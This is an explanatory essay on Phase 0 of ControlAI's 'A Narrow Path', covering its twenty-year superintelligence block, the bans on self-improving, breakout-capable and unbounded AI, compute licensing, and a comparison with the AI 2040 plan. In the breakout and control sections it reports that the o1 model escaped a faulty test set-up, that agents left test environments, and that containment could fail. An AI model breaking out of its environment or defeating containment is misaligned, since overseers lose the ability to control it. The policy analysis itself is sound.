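# Phase 0 of A Narrow Path: ControlAI's proposed twenty-year block on superintelligence

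## What Phase 0 is, and why it asks for twenty years

*A Narrow Path* is a policy plan for preventing anyone from building artificial superintelligence. ControlAI, a nonprofit campaign group, published it in October 2024, with its founder and director, Andrea Miotti, as lead author. In the forum post announcing it, Miotti, davekasten and Tolga (2024) called it their best attempt at a comprehensive plan for dealing with the risk that AI drives humanity extinct. ControlAI defines superintelligence as AI more capable than humans across a general range of tasks. Miotti adds that such a system could exceed all humans combined.

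The plan has three phases. Phase 0, "Safety", consists of laws, institutions and a treaty meant to keep superintelligence from being built for twenty years. Phase 1, "Stability", would set up international oversight strong enough to survive rivalry between states and attempts by rogue developers. Phase 2, "Flourishing", would develop a science of intelligence and then use it to build powerful AI that stays a tool under human control. The goal of Phase 2 is "transformative AI", which Miotti distinguishes from superintelligence, so none of the phases ends with superintelligence.

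The numbering suggests a strict sequence, which worried an audience member at a webinar in November 2024. They feared that a few people or states might already hold all the power by the time governments had finished Phase 0. Robert Whitfield, who chairs the trustees of One World Trust, replied that work on Phase 1 can begin early, but that the pause has to come first. The exchange appears in Wood's *The Narrow Path* (2024). ControlAI has since turned the plan into briefs for individual countries and a lobbying campaign, which it describes in *The Direct Institutional Plan*.

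The plan uses two terms throughout. Compute is the computing power that developers use to train or run an AI. "Found system" is a term ControlAI coined for an AI produced by mathematical optimisation rather than designed by a programmer. The engineers behind ChatGPT, for example, wrote a training procedure that adjusted billions of numbers until the outputs were good. Nobody can reliably tell from those numbers what the system will do. Nearly everything that people now call AI is a found system, unlike a hand-coded tax calculator.

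### The case for stopping first

Miotti explained the reasoning at length in October 2024, in the Future of Life Institute Podcast's *Andrea Miotti on a Narrow Path to Safe, Transformative AI*. He argues that AI developers find out what a model can do only after they have trained it, and sometimes are still finding out a year later, whereas an engineer can calculate how many cars a bridge will carry before it is built. Developers also have no unit for measuring intelligence. People can rank a rock, a flower and a mouse by intuition, but they have no instrument to measure whether a model is at the level of a cat, a dog or a person. Miotti compares this to the study of heat before thermometers.

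The next problem is control. The companies are building agents, systems that act on their own in the world, and Miotti thinks it is more accurate to model a capable agent as an adversary than as a weapon that does nothing until someone fires it. No one has a method for controlling an adversary smarter than its keepers. Wood doubts that researchers could safely work on the problem in sealed laboratories, because supposedly secure biological laboratories have a long history of leaks and a powerful enough AI might escape by psychological as well as physical means. On this view, some experiments should be forbidden until people know how they will turn out.

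Competition is also a problem, because when one company races ahead, another joins the race, promising to be more careful. A company that found a way to control its systems could not make its rivals adopt it, and a country could restrict all its own companies but not those of another country. Since no one knows how long the science will take, and superintelligence may arrive sooner, Miotti concludes that governments must stop its development first and let the science catch up.

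The interviewer objected that developers already have scaling laws, measured regularities that show a model's error falling smoothly as compute and data grow, so perhaps they can predict more than Miotti allows. Miotti replied that these are observations without a theory to explain them. People who know them well can predict that ten times the compute will give a more powerful model, but not at what point it will code or persuade as well as a human. Compute is also only a proxy for ability. The "Chinchilla" scaling laws, which revised earlier advice on how to divide compute between model size and data, led to large gains for the same compute, and OpenAI's o1 model improved its answers by using more compute while answering.

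The other objection was that training on human feedback, in which people's ratings of a model's answers become its reward, seems to produce helpful, well-behaved chatbots. Miotti likens the method to using sweets and a stick to raise an animal one does not understand. This changes how the animal behaves in front of the trainer but reveals little about what it has learned or how it will act elsewhere. Miotti adds that the companies themselves do not expect the method to work for superintelligence.

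A third way out would be a natural ceiling on machine intelligence near the human level. Chris Scammell of the AI company Conjecture, whose answer Wood prints, points out that chess programs became far better than human players, and that humanity as a whole is already much smarter than any one person. Scammell grants that some ceiling may exist, but sees no reason to expect it near the human level.

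The point about prediction is the best supported, but it does not justify a ban by itself. Nobody can predict everything a new drug will do either, and regulators respond by requiring trials. A ban follows only if the first serious failure might be impossible to recover from, leaving no chance to learn from trials. Miotti believes this and calls extinction the default outcome, though he acknowledges that some people are sceptical. The interview contains little argument for this beyond the comparison with an adversary. The disagreement seems to depend on whether methods that work on systems of roughly human ability would also work on stronger ones, or at least help researchers find methods that do. Someone who thinks they would can accept everything Miotti says about ignorance and competition and still prefer slowing the race to halting it.

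The documentation in the plan's introduction was uneven. One early reader checked its factual claims against the footnotes and judged that about half held up:

- For the claim that AI can now rival humanity, the authors cited a magazine article from March 2023 whose author had given ChatGPT an IQ test. The reader thought the claim probably true and the source useless for it.
- A claim that relied on "reasonable" estimates had no source at all.
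- The claim that political leaders, scientists and company heads acknowledge a risk of extinction mostly held. The footnotes led to statements by Rishi Sunak, Ursula von der Leyen and Sam Altman and to two well-known open letters. But the authors also cited a report by the firm Gladstone as if it showed that the US government recognised the risk, and it does not show that.
- The reader also passed the claim that companies publicly treat superintelligence as a matter of "when" and not "if". A second reader objected that one of the two sources was an Anthropic employee's personal essay, and that both sources were full of words like "could" and "possibility".

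These faults are normal for advocacy, as the first reader said. They weaken the introduction's claim of a settled consensus, but they don't affect the argument about prediction and control, which doesn't depend on what a chief executive said.

### Four conditions and six policies

Phase 0 has four safety conditions. No AI may improve other AIs. No AI may be able to break out of its computing environment. No AI may be "unbounded", which means its developer cannot show in advance which dangerous things it will be unable to do. And the general intelligence of AI systems must stay below a limit. Miotti treats the first two as foundational, because an AI that can rewrite itself or break out makes every other safeguard worthless.

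Six policies put the conditions into effect:

1. A ban on developing superintelligence.
2. A ban on AIs that can break out of their environment.
3. A ban on found systems that improve other found systems.
4. A rule that developers may deploy an AI only with a valid safety justification, a documented argument that it will stay within stated limits.
5. A licensing system, with limits on compute, to hold down general intelligence.
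6. An international treaty that commits states to the same red lines.

ControlAI does not want to stop all AI development. Miotti expects that at current rates most labour will be automated even without superintelligence, and that schools and workplaces will look completely different within five to ten years.

### Where the number comes from

Asked why twenty years and not five or fifty, Miotti gave two reasons. The first is that a number works as a "forcing function". Policy ideas tend to stay vague, and people can always claim that a vague idea helps a little. With a target, he and his co-authors have to ask whether all the measures together would really stop superintelligence for that long. Miotti compares this to working through a mathematical proof.

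That is a good reason to set a number, but hardly a reason to choose twenty, since ten years would force the same exercise and forty would force a stricter version of it. There is a better argument for twenty, although Miotti does not make it in the interview. In 2024 ControlAI estimated that superintelligence was three to fifteen years away. If it would have taken twelve years anyway, its absence after ten would not show that the block had worked. A real test has to last longer than fifteen years, and twenty is long enough. This argument gives no reason to prefer twenty years to forty.

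Miotti's second reason is that governments are slow. He thinks that states moving very fast could create the institutions, agree on the rules and lay the scientific foundations in less than twenty years, but planners habitually underestimate how long such work takes, and this deadline must not be missed. According to Miotti, people who know how long institutions take to build tend to find twenty years too short. This argument favours twenty years over ten, but it favours forty at least as much. Miotti's own example is discouraging, since thermometry needed more than a century to get from the first crude instruments to standard scales. Miotti also agreed with the interviewer's suggestion that the figure gives people something to rally around. That may be the most candid explanation for choosing twenty years, a round number that is longer than the danger is expected to take to arrive and short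 enough to campaign for.

It is unclear whether the six policies would pass the twenty-year test. Gideon Daniel Giftson T reviewed all six for a research sprint in June 2025, and Longterm Wiki's *Apart Research* reproduces the summary. Giftson proposed several changes, including oversight that starts with chip manufacturing, but concluded that even the revised policies would not guarantee twenty years. The summary includes no calculation to support this conclusion, so it mainly shows that a sympathetic reader assessed the policies and was not convinced.

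### The ten-year alternative

One has to look elsewhere for an argument against a longer block. The AI Futures Project is a nonprofit whose scenario *AI 2027* ended in either human extinction or an irreversible concentration of power. In July 2026 it followed that warning with a recommendation, *AI 2040* (Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues, 2026). *AI 2040* describes a world in which superintelligence would have arrived in 2030, but the American and Chinese governments delay it until 2040. It calls this course Plan A and stresses that it is a recommendation, not a forecast. Daniel Kokotajlo told Axios (*First look*, 2026) that the basic reason for delay is to give society more time to prepare and to solve the problems, a reason ControlAI would share.

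The two proposals differ on what happens during the delay. Under Plan A, capabilities keep rising. Both countries move almost all AI chips into data centres that the other side can audit, and together they gradually raise a shared limit on AI capabilities. In the mid-2030s they pause at AIs on the level of the most gifted humans. They then use these AIs, under guard, to work out how to align stronger ones, which means making them reliably have the goals people intend. Phase 0 rules this out. It forbids AIs that improve AIs, and Miotti thinks the danger zone starts once a machine is as generally capable as a person. Human researchers would therefore have to do the science under ControlAI's plan, whereas Plan A would have billions of AI researchers. This partly explains why ControlAI asks for twenty years and Plan A for about ten.

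Scott Alexander, who wrote a little of the scenario, argues against taking longer just to be safe in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026). He says that agreements between rivals decay, citing the American-Russian START treaties, which lasted a few decades before the last one expired in 2026, and the nuclear deal with Iran, which barely lasted two years. A longer delay also gives cheaters time to succeed. The AI Futures Project estimates that inspectors could locate 98.5% of existing chips, and that a secret project using the rest would need somewhat more than a decade to reach a decisive advantage. Meanwhile, hardware and algorithms improve until a dangerous AI no longer needs a data centre that anyone can find. Alexander adds that a long delay leaves humanity exposed to other dangers, such as engineered pandemics, that AI might have helped to prevent.

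These points count heavily against forty years, while twenty looks difficult but possible. The START treaties lasted more than twenty years. The estimate for a secret project is the more serious problem, though it doesn't fully apply to Phase 0. Under Plan A all AI research is public, so a secret project can use everyone else's discoveries. ControlAI's restrictions would leave it fewer discoveries to use. But a secret project matters more when everyone else has stopped advancing, because even a modest AI would then be ahead of the others.

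The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* compares Plan A with four other courses the United States might take, labelled B, C, D and S. Plan D is roughly the present race. Plan S, a shutdown, is closest to Phase 0, although Phase 0 would leave much more AI in use. The main argument against Plan S is Alexander's argument against long delays, that the pause eventually breaks down and the race resumes where it left off. Critics of Plan A have replied that governments could dismantle the factories that make advanced chips, leaving little to resume the race with. A member of the project's team conceded that this might be as good as Plan A or better, but was unsure.

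### How soon the block would have to start

ControlAI's estimate of three to fifteen years ran from late 2027 to 2039. Miotti based the near end on general opinion in the field and a blog post by Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. The far end allowed for the possibility that adding compute stops producing gains and progress has to come from better algorithms. In July 2026 the AI Futures Project thought that companies would probably build smarter-than-human AI within one to ten years. By November its forecasts were much earlier. Its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* reported that all the authors expected AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown, and that they gave a 35 to 65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Their main evidence was an estimate that AI is already speeding up research at one laboratory.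 These forecasts fall at the very start of ControlAI's range, the part that looked alarmist in 2024.

Miotti said in 2024 that the exact date does not matter much, since three years and fifteen would both mean real trouble without a plan. That is fair as an argument that governments should act, but the date matters a great deal for Phase 0. Miotti wants a long block because governments are slow, and their slowness is also a reason to doubt that the block could begin in time. Plan A has the same difficulty. In its scenario, Washington and Beijing reach their agreement in 2029, about two years after its authors now expect AI to match the best AI researchers.

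## The four kinds of AI that Phase 0 would ban

Phase 0 would ban superintelligent AIs, AIs that improve other AIs, AIs that can break out of their environment, and unbounded AIs. ControlAI's 2025 brief for American lawmakers, *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*, describes each ban in about a sentence. The bans would apply to every developer, even one whose models are too small to need a licence. Miotti wants several bans because no single measure, such as a cap on compute, captures everything that makes an AI powerful.

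### Superintelligence

Under the brief, AI "must not surpass human intelligence in general tasks". That is the purpose of the whole phase, but a regulator could not apply this as written because ControlAI doesn't specify which humans it means or how many tasks count.

This matters for the strongest models of 2026, which surpass people at some tasks but not others. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, reports in *When AI builds itself* that Claude can already match or outperform skilled people at carrying out a well-specified experiment. People are still better at choosing which problems matter, which results to trust and when to abandon an approach, although Anthropic sees early signs that Claude's research judgement is improving.

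The best models may well have crossed ControlAI's line already if the comparison is with an average adult doing ordinary office work, and the ban would then take products off the market. They have not crossed it if the comparison is with the leading expert in every field. Under that standard, a model could stay legal for years because of one persistent weakness, however dangerous it was in other ways.

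A regulator would have to pick something in between. The brief leaves thresholds to a board of experts and mentions "general intelligence benchmarks" without naming one. Miotti thinks nobody has a way to measure intelligence, so it is unclear what the board would use. A system also gets a score only after training, so a forbidden one would already exist by then.

The ban is easier to enforce against people who are openly trying to build superintelligence. ControlAI writes in its campaign plan of banning the "deliberate development" of superintelligence, and Miotti notes that some companies say it is their goal. A prosecutor could prove intent from their announcements without measuring anything. Presumably the companies would then stop announcing that goal and keep training bigger general models.

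The wording is also hard to reconcile with Miotti's expectation that, at current rates, AI will automate the vast majority of labour even without superintelligence. A single model that could do most jobs would match people across a general range of tasks, which is very nearly what the ban describes. Thousands of narrow tools might do the work instead. A general model might also equal human workers without surpassing them, but if it works day and night and costs little, it is already better in most ways that an employer cares about. Current rates of automation also depend on general models continuing to improve, which Phase 0 is meant to stop beyond a certain point. The ban would leave a lot of useful AI, but probably less than Miotti suggests.

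ControlAI has since tried defining superintelligence by what it could do to a state. Its *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, drafted for the British Parliament in 2026, covers any AI that could seriously damage national security by neutralising, circumventing or otherwise defeating the armed forces, government, intelligence services or police. ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment* has a similar definition, based on the ability to compromise national security and escape human oversight.

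These definitions don't depend on measuring intelligence, and they are closer to what ControlAI fears. But they might cover a hacking program with no general intelligence, and nobody can safely test whether an AI could defeat an army. The bill therefore also restricts four skills that evaluators can test one at a time: hacking, manipulating people, acquiring money and developing dangerous technology. If a developer's work had materially improved one of these skills, a court deciding whether the developer was reckless would presume a substantial risk of superintelligence.

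### AIs that improve AIs

Miotti argues that an AI that improves itself or other AIs would outgrow any limit a government had set. It would also work at machine speed, he argues, and people who do not understand today's systems would have little chance of following what was happening.

To spare ordinary software, ControlAI limits the ban to found systems that improve other found systems. People could still improve AIs, and hand-written code could still optimise other hand-written code. Ordinary training also seems to stay legal, because programmers write the procedure that adjusts a model's numbers. The US brief is more loosely worded. It would bar AI systems from improving other AI systems, "particularly those not directly written by humans", which emphasises found systems but doesn't limit the ban to them.

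In the Future of Life Institute Podcast interview, Miotti said that GPT-4 considerably helping to develop GPT-5 would be a clear violation, but that developers could use an AI to transcribe their meetings. Both AIs are found systems, and good notes may also help the developers a little, so the cases differ in how much the AI contributes.

Under the definition, Nvidia could keep using AI to design chips, because a chip is not a found system. But better chips speed up AI development just as better code does. ControlAI seems to have changed its mind about this, because its 2026 bill counts the design of specialised AI hardware as AI research.

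The interviewer also asked about an OpenAI researcher who uses code written by a language model to improve OpenAI's systems. Miotti did not say whether the ban would cover this. He said that such help lies on a spectrum and becomes more dangerous as people delegate more of the work. He thought companies should have protocols against full self-improvement and teach their staff about the danger, and that courts could settle the edge cases. Leaving edge cases to courts is normal, but this one was already common in 2024. Miotti mentioned that Anthropic and OpenAI were using their current models to speed up the engineers building the next ones.

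A LessWrong reader objected to this ban when Miotti and colleagues announced the plan on the forum. The reader argued that the ban added little protection beyond the rest of the plan, and that it would be either too unpopular to implement or too weak to be useful. The reader suggested that a less burdensome plan could keep the other three conditions and rely more on policies that react to events. ControlAI replied that the found-systems definition greatly reduces the burden, because the ban then applies to a very small part of all AI activity and leaves most harmless software alone. The reader responded that ChatGPT and nearly every other useful AI are found systems, so the ban was still fairly onerous.

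The rejoinder is right about the definition, but the ban is still fairly narrow because it restricts only one use of AI. A hospital could still draft letters with ChatGPT, because doing so does not improve another found system. Nearly all the direct burden would fall on AI developers.

The complaint that the ban adds little is less convincing. Another reader of the same post pointed out that governments cannot easily block algorithmic progress by monitoring large data centres. A ban on using AI for the research targets that progress directly, even if inspectors would struggle to enforce it.

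### What the ban would stop in 2026

AI developers now depend on AI far more than they did at the time of that exchange. The best public figures come from Anthropic. In May 2026 Claude wrote more than 80% of the code added to Anthropic's codebase, up from a few per cent before February 2025. The typical engineer was adding eight times as much code per day as in 2024, though Anthropic warns that counting lines overstates the gain. In March it polled 130 research staff, whose median estimate was that they produced about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview as they would have without any AI. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower.

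Claude also runs experiments. Anthropic gives each new model code that trains a small AI and asks it to make the code run faster. Claude Opus 4 made it about three times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast.

In another project, agents investigated whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The measure was how much of the gap they could close between the weak supervisor's performance and that of the strong model when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed 23% of the gap in about a week, and the agents closed 97%. The result did not transfer cleanly to full-size models. People chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, but the agents designed every experiment themselves.

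Nobody knows how much faster AI is advancing as a result. The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, reports that Anthropic's benchmarks suggest a new, higher trend since the Mythos models, but independent benchmarks by the research group Epoch AI showed no recent speed-up as of August 2026.

If strictly enforced, the ban would end Anthropic's current way of writing most of its code. It would also seem to forbid common training methods in which one model produces data for another or grades its answers. The project on supervising stronger models would have to stop too, although it was safety research. An exemption for safety research would be hard to write, because a method that makes a strong model easier to supervise may also make it more useful.

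Someone would still have to decide how much help counts as "considerable". *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (Clymer, Duan and colleagues, 2025) offers a test that a regulator could at least try to apply. It considers most of a laboratory's research and engineering automated once giving up AI agents would reduce the laboratory's productivity more than laying off half its software engineers and researchers.

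A rough calculation shows where that line falls. If AI multiplies each person's output by *m*, giving it up loses a share of 1 − 1/*m*. Laying off half the staff loses about half, so a laboratory crosses the line when *m* is greater than 2. At the fourfold gain that Anthropic's staff reported, the loss would be three quarters, so Anthropic has probably crossed the line even if its staff exaggerate a good deal. The calculation uses output per person as a measure of research progress, which also depends on compute. Clymer and colleagues want developers to have safeguards in place by the time they cross the line, not to stop development there. These safeguards include a thorough understanding of how their systems are trained and tools to detect agents that misuse compute.

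In 2024, a group of scientists from several countries proposed a milder rule, that no AI should improve itself or other AIs without explicit human approval and assistance. Clymer and colleagues observe that it is unclear what would count as meaningful approval. ControlAI tries to answer this in its bill, which would make it a crime to pursue AI research in which an AI shapes the aims, designs or methods, unless a person has specified or approved them before each material stage.

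This wording would probably allow an engineer to tell Claude what to build, but probably not allow a company to have its agents design every experiment. The bill therefore largely permits the case that Miotti left open. That makes the ban easier to adopt but weaker, since a manager can approve a stage of research without understanding it. Anthropic already foresees that people may not be able to review code as fast as Claude writes it.

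Salib (2026), in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, doubts that self-improvement is as likely as most people assume. Salib argues that an AI able to improve itself would have reason to fear a more capable system, much as humans do, even if that system were an improved version of itself, and concludes that regulators should focus more on other risks. The argument is about what an AI would choose, but people at the laboratories are now telling their AIs to work on self-improvement. An AI's fear of its successor would slow that work only if the AI refused to do it or did it badly.

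### Pacing automated research instead

In July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for "pacing" automated AI development. IFP found the term vague and proposed a definition. Under this definition, officials would specify which kinds of automated research are likely to pose severe risks and set thresholds for them. If research crossed a threshold, the government would give companies incentives to move staff and compute to other work, such as spreading existing AI through the economy or making further automation safer.

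IFP does not argue that today's automation justifies such a step. Its 23 recommendations are preparations, including disclosure rules, a larger budget for the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and technology to check that other countries keep to an agreement.

Pacing would let AI continue doing safety research, and little would be lost if automated research never led to a dangerous acceleration. But IFP accepts that capabilities might still improve much faster under pacing than they do today. So pacing could not replace the ban in a plan to hold off superintelligence for twenty years.

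The choice between them depends mostly on how much warning there would be. In the most worrying scenarios that IFP considers, jumps in ability as large as the one that came with Claude Mythos happen every week or every day. Officials would hardly have time to notice that research had crossed a threshold and redirect a company's resources. They could set the thresholds well below that point, but much of the information they would need is inside the companies, which is why IFP puts disclosure first. ControlAI's ban avoids the timing problem by starting at once, but it would also stop a great deal of useful work that may be harmless.

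### Breakout

Under the US brief, AI systems must not escape their designated environments. Miotti compares an AI that can escape to a prisoner who can open the cell door, which makes the cell useless. The brief also prohibits AI systems from accessing external systems or networks, "even with authorisation", if the regulator considers the extent of the access unsafe. A developer could therefore break the rule by deliberately giving an agent too much access.

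The company must show that it is not intentionally developing an AI that can break out. If it discovers that an AI has this ability, it must remove or constrain the ability. If it cannot, the AI should not exist. Miotti wants outside inspectors to judge whether a breakout has occurred, because people disagree even about well-documented cases. His example is a security exercise that OpenAI gave its o1 model in 2024. The exercise was faulty, and the model solved it by getting out of the set-up it had been given and starting a new one, though it never left the server. Miotti counts this as breaking through one of several boundaries. According to IFP, AI agents left their test environments in several incidents in 2026.

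The interviewer suggested that companies hardly need such a rule, since no hedge fund wants its trading model to exceed its permissions. Miotti replied that everyone also has an incentive not to go extinct, yet companies still build dangerous systems. An agent with access to everything is more useful in the short term, so competition pushes companies to grant more access. Legal liability would strengthen the incentive to be careful, but Miotti wants binding rules as well.

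Proving that an AI cannot break out is much harder than proving that it did not. Its ability to break out depends partly on how secure its environment is, so a model that fails a hundred times in one environment may succeed in a less secure one. The skills needed to break out are also hard to remove from a good programming model. Anthropic reports that Mythos Preview found more than ten thousand serious security flaws in its first weeks of use on important software. This helps people defend computer systems, but a model that can find such flaws may also find them in the system meant to contain it. In practice, the company would have to prove that its containment was strong enough, and a regulator would have to decide how much proof to accept.

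### Unbounded AI

The US brief's sentence on unbounded AI is misworded. It bars developers from building or deploying an AI "unless a robust safety case cannot be made", which taken literally would permit only AIs that nobody can show to be safe. ControlAI means that developers may go ahead only if they can make a robust safety case about the AI's dangerous capabilities.

Other fields already use safety cases, which ControlAI also calls safety justifications. The British Ministry of Defence defines a safety case as an argument, supported by a body of evidence, that a system is safe for a given use in a given environment. The World Economic Forum (2025) uses this definition in discussing red lines for AI. Miotti argues that without a safety case, the other limits on an AI are based on guesses, because nobody knows everything it can do.

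Miotti thinks developers can already work out the limits of some AIs in advance, as engineers do for a bridge. A neural network that has learned only from images of cancer, and can output only text about them, is very unlikely to hack a computer or improve itself. AlphaFold is far more powerful, but it can output only predictions of protein structures.

Both are found systems, and their developers understand their inner workings no better than those of ChatGPT. The confidence comes from their narrow range of inputs and outputs. A general model lacks that protection because its output can be a computer program, instructions for making a weapon or a command to another machine.

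The interviewer therefore suggested that "unbounded" means "general". Miotti disagreed, saying that a developer could in principle bound a general model, and would need to do so only for capabilities that are illegal or that regulators consider dangerous, such as helping someone make biological weapons. A developer might show, for instance, that the model had never seen chemical data and had not worked out chemistry from the rest of its training. Better tools for examining a model's inner workings might provide the proof instead. Miotti accepts that nobody has yet bounded a general model.

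Whether one could pass today depends on the kind of argument a regulator would accept. *Safety Cases* (2024) distinguishes four kinds. An argument from inability is that the AI could not cause an unacceptable outcome in any realistic setting. An argument from control relies on safeguards around a capable AI, an argument from trustworthiness relies on the AI's good behaviour, and an argument from deference relies on the judgement of other AIs that have earned trust.

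To show that an AI is not unbounded under Miotti's definition, a developer would have to argue that it lacks certain abilities. A small, weak chatbot might pass, but the leading models of 2026 would almost certainly fail. A developer could try to remove chemistry from the training data, but not programming, which is closely related to hacking, because it is one of the main things customers pay for.

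ControlAI's campaign plan is more lenient because it requires companies to show that an AI "will not use" forbidden capabilities, so they could rely on filters, monitoring and evidence of good behaviour. Some general models might pass that test, but regulators would then be relying on the kind of safeguards that Miotti expects to fail against a sufficiently capable AI. Read strictly, the rule would remove today's leading general models from the market long before anyone had to decide whether they were superintelligent.

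## Licences and compute limits

Phase 0 combines its bans with a licensing system based on compute. Regulators need a measure they can use before an AI exists, when nobody can test its abilities. Developers can estimate how much compute a training run will use before they start it, and outsiders can check the estimate by monitoring the chips.

The basic unit is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on a computer. Engineers measure the size of a training run in FLOP and the speed of a data centre in FLOP per second (FLOP/s). Miotti and colleagues gave no thresholds in the 2024 forum post announcing the plan, but ControlAI's 2025 briefs give thresholds that are the same in the American, British and general versions.

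### The regulator and its licences

ControlAI wants Congress to turn the US AI Safety Institute, set up in 2023 to study advanced AI, into an independent regulator outside the Department of Commerce. The president would nominate its commissioners and the Senate would confirm them, with the seats split almost evenly between the parties. Fees from AI companies could pay for it, as drug companies' fees help pay for the Food and Drug Administration. In Britain, the AI Security Institute would become the regulator and answer to the science ministry.

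Developers would need a licence to train any model with more than 10^25 FLOP. The application would have to include detailed plans for managing the risks of building and deploying the model, with procedures for shutting it down if those risks become unacceptable. In its British brief, ControlAI also wants the plans to match the commitments companies made at the 2024 AI summit in Seoul.

Cloud providers and data centres operating above 10^17 FLOP/s would need a compute licence. They would have to track their hardware and, as banks do, verify who their customers are. The regulator could then find out who is renting enough chips for a large training run. Miotti hopes chips will eventually have built-in mechanisms to measure how much compute a run uses and confirm that the developer's licence is still valid.

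The application licence is for companies that build products on a licensed model. They would declare the product's purpose and the sectors that will use it. This requirement is meant to stop a developer from building a dangerous general model and then seeking approval for only one narrow use. Approval would be automatic for a product that closely resembles a licensed one and adds no significant capabilities. A company that modifies a licensed model would also have to show that the new version still complies.

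Gideon Daniel Giftson T, whose review appears in Longterm Wiki's *Red Teaming A Narrow Path*, found this framework inequitable. Automatic approval would spare small companies some paperwork, but the burden would still be heavier for a start-up than for Google.

A board of experts would set the thresholds and could order the shutdown of dangerous models and applications. In its general brief, ControlAI adds that the regulator could revoke the licences of a developer that breaks one of the four bans, delete its AI systems and pursue criminal charges. *A Narrow Path* goes further and would let regulators stop a training run or a whole project, have the team fired and, in extreme cases, dissolve the company and auction its assets. This assumes that regulators are independent enough to act, which is doubtful in China. Still, such severe penalties make some sense, since a fine would hardly deter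 a company that expected to win a race to superintelligence.

The briefs set no maximum size for a model. A developer with a convincing risk plan could get a licence to train at 10^27 FLOP or more, so the system limits models' general intelligence only if the regulator is willing to refuse licences. Miotti and Wasil's earlier paper, *Taking control* (2023), proposed a firmer limit, a global cap on the compute that anyone could use to train an AI.

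### How long a training run takes

The time a training run takes is its size divided by the speed of the data centre. At 10^17 FLOP/s, a run of 10^25 FLOP takes 10^8 seconds, or about 3.2 years, so a developer who stayed just below the threshold for a compute licence would need more than three years to reach the threshold for a training licence. At 10^20 FLOP/s, the same run takes 10^5 seconds, or about 28 hours.

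*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research nonprofit, has figures that can be used to convert these speeds into numbers of chips. An Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip, performs about 10^15 FLOP/s. Chips are idle for about half of a training run, but less precise arithmetic makes them twice as fast, so the effects roughly cancel out. The threshold for a compute licence is then about 100 H100s, which cost about $3 million in 2025. A data centre at 10^20 FLOP/s has about 100,000 H100s.

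The 2024 plan limits the total computing power of each data centre as well as requiring licences. Miotti explained on the Future of Life Institute Podcast that a licence does not slow a large data centre down, so the regulator might have only a day to react if the owner decided to break the law. He borrows the idea of "breakout time" from nuclear arms control, where it means the time a state would need to build a bomb after deciding to break its promises. *AI Breakout Time*, an essay on LessWrong, cites the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran as a precedent and argues that the deal collapsed for political reasons that had little to do with its use of breakout time.

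Miotti calls the limit "pretty high" and wants it to leave a breakout time of years, but it is hard to have both. To get at least three years' warning of a run of 10^27 FLOP, regulators would have to cap each data centre at about 10^19 FLOP/s, or roughly 10,000 H100s. The largest data centres already have more than ten times as many.

A developer could also spread a training run over several sites. Ten data centres just below the licensing threshold could together perform 10^25 FLOP in under four months. Miotti replied that this is inefficient, because chips must exchange data constantly and the internet is much slower than a data centre's internal cables. He expects inspections and sanctions to deal with developers who try anyway. But a violator may accept considerable inefficiency, and ten sites at half their normal efficiency would still finish in under eight months.

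### Why a fixed threshold loses its force

The main technical objection is that developers need less compute every year to reach a given level of ability. Anson Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that the amount falls to a third each year, and Scher and colleagues use this figure. MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* reports that more recent data point to a much faster decline, but gives no number.

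Even at the slower rate of halving each year, the compute needed to train an equally capable model falls about a million-fold over twenty years. If it falls to a third each year, the reduction is about 3.5 billion-fold. The table applies both rates to a model that takes 10^25 FLOP to train today and shows how long sixteen H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would need to train one just as capable.

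| Years from now | Compute needed halves each year | Compute needed falls to a third each year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 years | 20 years |
| 5 | 7½ months | 1 month |
| 10 | 1 week | 3 hours |
| 20 | 10 minutes | a fifth of a second |

Progress would surely slow before anyone could train such a model in a fifth of a second, so the last row is not a forecast. But if the trend continues for only five or ten years, a small company or a rich hobbyist will be able to do what now requires a licence.

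A model of that kind is not superintelligent, so the threshold could become useless for controlling today's abilities and still prevent superintelligence. That depends on how much compute it would take to build superintelligence with today's methods. If requirements halve each year, a fixed threshold of 10^25 FLOP would still cover a superintelligence in year twenty only if building one today would take more than 10^31 FLOP. That is some 20,000 times the compute of the largest training runs of late 2025, which Epoch AI put at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. If requirements fall by two-thirds each year, building one today would have to take 70 million times as much compute as those runs. Nobody knows the true figure, but people who expect AI to beat top experts at nearly everything within a few years, as the AI Futures Project does, can hardly believe it is that high.

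### Compute spent after training

The training licence doesn't count inference compute, which models such as OpenAI's o1 use to improve their answers. A developer could therefore stay below 10^25 FLOP in training and make up some of the difference with inference compute, and this becomes easier as the price of computing falls. The European Union's AI Act uses the same figure to identify models that pose a systemic risk. According to *Beyond the Threshold*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, critics already question that threshold because some models may become risky through inference compute or more efficient designs.

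Miotti accepts that inference compute "challenges" a system based on compute, but denies that it defeats the system. The compute licence somewhat supports his view, since it covers large data centres whatever they are used for. The regulator would therefore know where large-scale inference happens and who pays for it. But the briefs set no limit on how much compute a customer may use.

*Keep the Future Human*, a proposal by Anthony Aguirre, would limit inference as well as training. Chips could have meters that allow a set amount of computing, after which the user would need new permission. If each allowance were small, a regulator could shut down a model by withholding the next allowance. This would close the gap left by limiting only training, but it would also give officials some control over the everyday use of AI, which ControlAI mostly wants to leave alone.

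Scher and colleagues hoped to avoid such controls by stopping earlier. As long as no existing model is dangerous, they argue, governments can concentrate on training. Once a model can cause a catastrophe or do much of the work of AI research, governments also have to control its use, which requires more intrusive measures. This argument is weaker now than it was in November 2025, because Claude now writes most of Anthropic's code and runs many of its experiments. If a block began in 2027, models that speed up AI research would already exist, and a limit on new training would not stop their use.

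### What other safeguards could add

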